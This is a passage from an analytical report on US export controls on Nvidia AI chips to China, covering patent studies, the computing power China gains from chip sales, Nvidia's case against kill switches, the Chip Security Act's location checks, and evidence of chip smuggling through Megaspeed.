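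The direction of the effect fits Huang's argument, but its size is hard to translate into progress on China's own chips, because a patent may never lead to a useful product. The share of suppliers that applied for any related patent also rose by only 4.4 percentage points, so a fairly small group of suppliers probably accounted for much of the increase in patents.

Studies of the Entity List disagree. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 listed Chinese firms found in a patent database with similar unlisted ones. Listing reduced the number and quality of a firm's patents. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors, and it was smaller for firms with many patents. Patenting rose modestly among Chinese firms in fields whose technology the listed firms used.

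By contrast, Zhang et al. (2025) found that listing increased patent applications and research spending among companies on Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, which also covers publicly traded companies, found that research spending as a share of the business rose by 16.58% in the following year. These findings are partly compatible with the decline Cao and colleagues found, because a firm that loses its American partners can spend more on research and get less from it. The findings on patent numbers are harder to reconcile, though the studies cover different groups of firms.

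Together, the studies make it likely that export controls increase Chinese research effort. Huang's claim holds only if that effort also produces good chips in large numbers, and the evidence about memory and manufacturing addresses this more directly than patent counts do.

### What extra chips would add

McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. Selling chips to Chinese developers would relieve that shortage, which is the core of the security objection.

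Patel's worry about stronger models and more copies of them applies to every extra chip, whether Nvidia or Huawei makes it. A million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. If American companies reach a dangerous capability first, they also have time to repair software before others can use that capability to attack it.

Huang's reply that China already has enough computing power may be true for one such model, but it doesn't address the number of copies or later models. ChinaTalk argues that military users, like everyone else, will keep finding uses for more computing power, but it expects any lead in cyberattack to be short because defenders adapt. This limits what America gains from withholding chips, though a short lead can still be useful if companies use it to repair their systems.

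McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029. Deliveries have been far smaller, but the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November would still add the equivalent of about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year, by Epoch AI's measure.

Nvidia's sales would leave China with less computing power overall only if they reduced Huawei's output by more than they added. If Nvidia sold 600,000 H200s a year for three years, China would gain the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese memory. To offset the gain, the sales would have to reduce Huawei's production by nearly two years' worth at its 2028 level, which is hard to believe while Huawei sells everything it makes. Sales could still weaken Huawei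 as a business and keep developers on CUDA, but China would have stronger AI in the meantime.

### Nvidia as an unreliable supplier

A Chinese company choosing which chips to build on has to think about the next several years of American policy. After Washington's reversals on the H20, a buyer that had built its systems around Nvidia could not know whether it would be able to expand or replace them. Even a company that preferred CUDA had good reason to make its software work on Ascend too.

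This supports Huang's argument about the past, because the policy reversals made Huawei more attractive than its chips alone would have. But it weakens his argument about what sales could achieve now, because a new licence does not protect a buyer from the next policy change. Chinese companies would probably buy Nvidia's chips to relieve the current shortage while continuing to prepare to use Huawei's.

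Beijing appears to have drawn the same lesson. He Hui, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Omdia, told ABC News that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency". McGuire thought in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips, but Beijing went on to restrict the H200 too. It may be holding out for Blackwell, but it is more likely to be protecting the market for Chinese chips, since it is turning away chips its companies badly need.

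## Why does Nvidia reject kill switches, and does its case hold?

Chinese companies that buy Nvidia's chips risk losing future deliveries, and if someone in America could switch the chips off, they would also risk losing the use of those they already own. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published on Nvidia's blog on 5 August 2025, the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied that this was possible and argued that it never should be. His objections to kill switches are strong, but they barely apply to the main proposal before Congress, which was to check where exported chips are.

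### Pressure from Beijing and Washington

On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20. Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia sell that chip in China again. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

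Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips as a physicist, told Reuters in the spring that he was planning a bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. In May, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, with location checks as its immediate requirement. By August the White House was also considering chip tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

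Nvidia published Reber's post in both English and Chinese. The post assured Chinese customers that the chips had no hidden controls and urged American lawmakers not to add any. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) treated the post mainly as an attempt to reassure Chinese regulators and the public.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

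A kill switch lets someone disable a chip, whereas a backdoor is a hidden way into a device, which an intruder might use to shut it down or copy its data. Location verification only establishes where a chip is and need not let anyone control it. Reber mostly treats kill switches and backdoors as the same thing. But a kill switch that Congress required by law would be public, so his remark that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor doesn't apply to it.

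Cotton's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Licensed exporters would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. Neither requirement would disable a chip, but the bill would also have made the department study further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and mandate any it found appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which criticised the bill, took this to include slowing chips down or building in a kill switch. That is a fair reading, so Reber was criticising a real proposal.

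The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated three weeks before Reber's post, adds that nothing in the act directs the department to require a kill switch, location checks built into the hardware, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. Companies could comply through on-site audits instead of electronic checks.

This clause limits only what the act itself orders. It doesn't ban kill switches or stop the department from using other powers to require them. Supporters sometimes overstate the clause. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a point-by-point reply to Nvidia and other opponents, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

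The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department a year to require a mechanism for verifying whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Rehman thinks the bill is too weak, partly because it allows "periodic" inspections instead of requiring random ones.

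The Chip Security Act is not yet law. In November senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That group probably includes the Chip Security Act.

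### How well Reber's argument holds

Reber mainly argues that a built-in control is a single point of failure. If one secret can disable thousands of chips, whoever steals it can disable them all. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia has reason to worry about theft. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole two of its code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to pass off malware as Nvidia software. The theft also shows that Nvidia already holds secrets that could endanger many customers at once, and a kill switch would add a more dangerous one.

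Some of Reber's examples are less relevant. Nvidia lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the machines that use its chips, but Congress was concerned with AI accelerators, and the House draft would let the Commerce Department limit the act to data-centre products. A hostile shutdown of a large data centre would still be serious. Engineers could reduce that risk, for example by requiring several people to approve a shutdown, but they couldn't remove it. He calls such controls "always a bad idea" without weighing the remaining risk against the smuggling they might prevent.

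His historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that the US government announced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to keep calls private from everyone except the authorities. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal permission could combine the halves and listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could defeat the safeguard protecting this access, keeping the encryption while shutting the government out.

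Blaze's discovery therefore supports Reber less directly than his post suggests. It showed that the government's access could fail, not that criminals could use it to listen to calls. Reber's argument has better support from a 1997 warning by eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, that stores of keys kept for the authorities would be valuable targets and would make systems harder to secure. That warning applies to a kill switch, which also depends on a secret that gives power over other people's machines, but it applies much less to software that only reports a location.

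Finally, Reber distinguishes hardware controls from optional software that the owner controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature. Such software protects phone owners well because they want to find their phones. A company that has smuggled a chip into China doesn't want to report its location, so it would leave an optional feature off. A check meant to catch smuggling has to bind the owner in some way, even if it gives nobody the power to disable the chip.

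### The case for location checks

Apart from that reference to phones, Reber's post doesn't discuss location verification. Supporters of the idea usually propose timing a signal. A server in a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but the signal can't travel faster than light.

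The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the location check would be accurate to about 50 miles and argues that Nvidia could add it through a software update. The software wouldn't have access to the customer's data or the work the chip was doing, and the chip would keep running wherever it was. The Fund rejects the comparison to the Clipper chip for these reasons, and because companies would run the checks and alert the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

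The Fund then uses Nvidia's own words against it, quoting the claim that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". It leaves out the word "optional", which comes directly before "software features" in Reber's post. Nvidia could fairly object that a check required by law is not optional. But a compulsory location check is not a kill switch, and Reber's arguments about disabling chips don't show what would be wrong with such a check.

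Better objections are that any added software can contain flaws and that a record of where the world's AI chips are would interest spies. The check also can't locate a chip that never responds, although the silence would arouse suspicion. And a Chinese company may still be using a chip in a permitted country over the internet, which is why the November 2026 export rule covers remote use.

The feasibility objection looks weaker than it once did. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing,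 and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Nvidia's monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, makes his account believable. The company announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It could read data from the chips but not change how they worked. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

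On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they are outside the United States. The announcement did not require other customers to use it. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the new measures as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

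The requirement is consistent with Nvidia's promise not to build kill switches, because the software cannot stop a chip. But Nvidia no longer insists that such software be optional for everyone, and it has shown that a company can track chips without being able to disable them.

### What a denial can prove to a Chinese buyer

There is good reason to believe Reber, because Nvidia would lose customers around the world if someone found a secret kill switch in its chips. His denial itself adds little, since a company hiding a backdoor would say the same thing. Independent inspectors could look for one, but they would struggle to prove that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains none. They would also have to check again after each update to the software that runs inside the chip.

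Nvidia can't vouch for everything that happens after its products leave the factory, either. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. Nvidia replied, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", according to OODA Loop's news brief *Nvidia*. Even if that is true, a buyer could still receive a tracked server. Reber also couldn't promise what Congress would require in the chips a Chinese company ordered next year.

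Reber's post did not reassure Chinese state media. On 1 August the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had called on Nvidia to provide convincing proof that its chips were secure. Five days after the post, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, called the H20 unsafe and claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. The Chinese regulator had published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Beijing had an industrial reason to discourage purchases. The Decoder reported that Nvidia's location software aroused suspicion in Beijing in December 2025, even though it was optional. Showing Washington that it can locate its chips may therefore make it harder for Nvidia to sell them in China.

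### Were the chips reaching China?

Location checks are justified only if diversion is a real problem, and in 2025 Nvidia denied that it was. In early May the company dismissed smuggling stories told by Anthropic, which supports the export controls, as "tall tales". On 17 May Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and said that buyers monitored themselves carefully. But Nvidia's chips also go into much smaller machines, and location checks are meant to test buyers' promises.

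Others already thought smuggling was widespread. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, though the figure was very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Criminal cases followed. In March 2026, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment gave the Chip Security Act new urgency.

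Huang publicly changed his position on 3 December 2026, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and said he believed it had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He now described Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", a purpose Nvidia had declined to confirm a year earlier.

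When Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier denials, Huang answered, "It was not a lie." He said he had believed that Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, was not diverting chips. McGuire reports that Huang said he became aware of possible smuggling around 2025, which could have been before or after his statement in May. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. According to Mollman, Huang said that when Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's data centres, the company had seemed unwilling to let it examine some of the machines. By the time Reber published his post, Nvidia had already dropped a customer over doubts that a location check might have helped settle.

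American export rules also count deliberately ignoring warning signs as knowledge, so the legal question doesn't depend only on what Nvidia believed. McGuire points to possible warning signs at Megaspeed, which had no customers and no experience of running data centres when it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash and later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. After Nvidia stopped selling to it, Megaspeed reportedly continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers.

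Nobody has established publicly how many of Megaspeed's chips reached China, and Huang did not give senators a number. Investigators also have to determine whether Megaspeed was a front for Chinese buyers and what Nvidia knew about it. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator is demanding Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told Nvidia.
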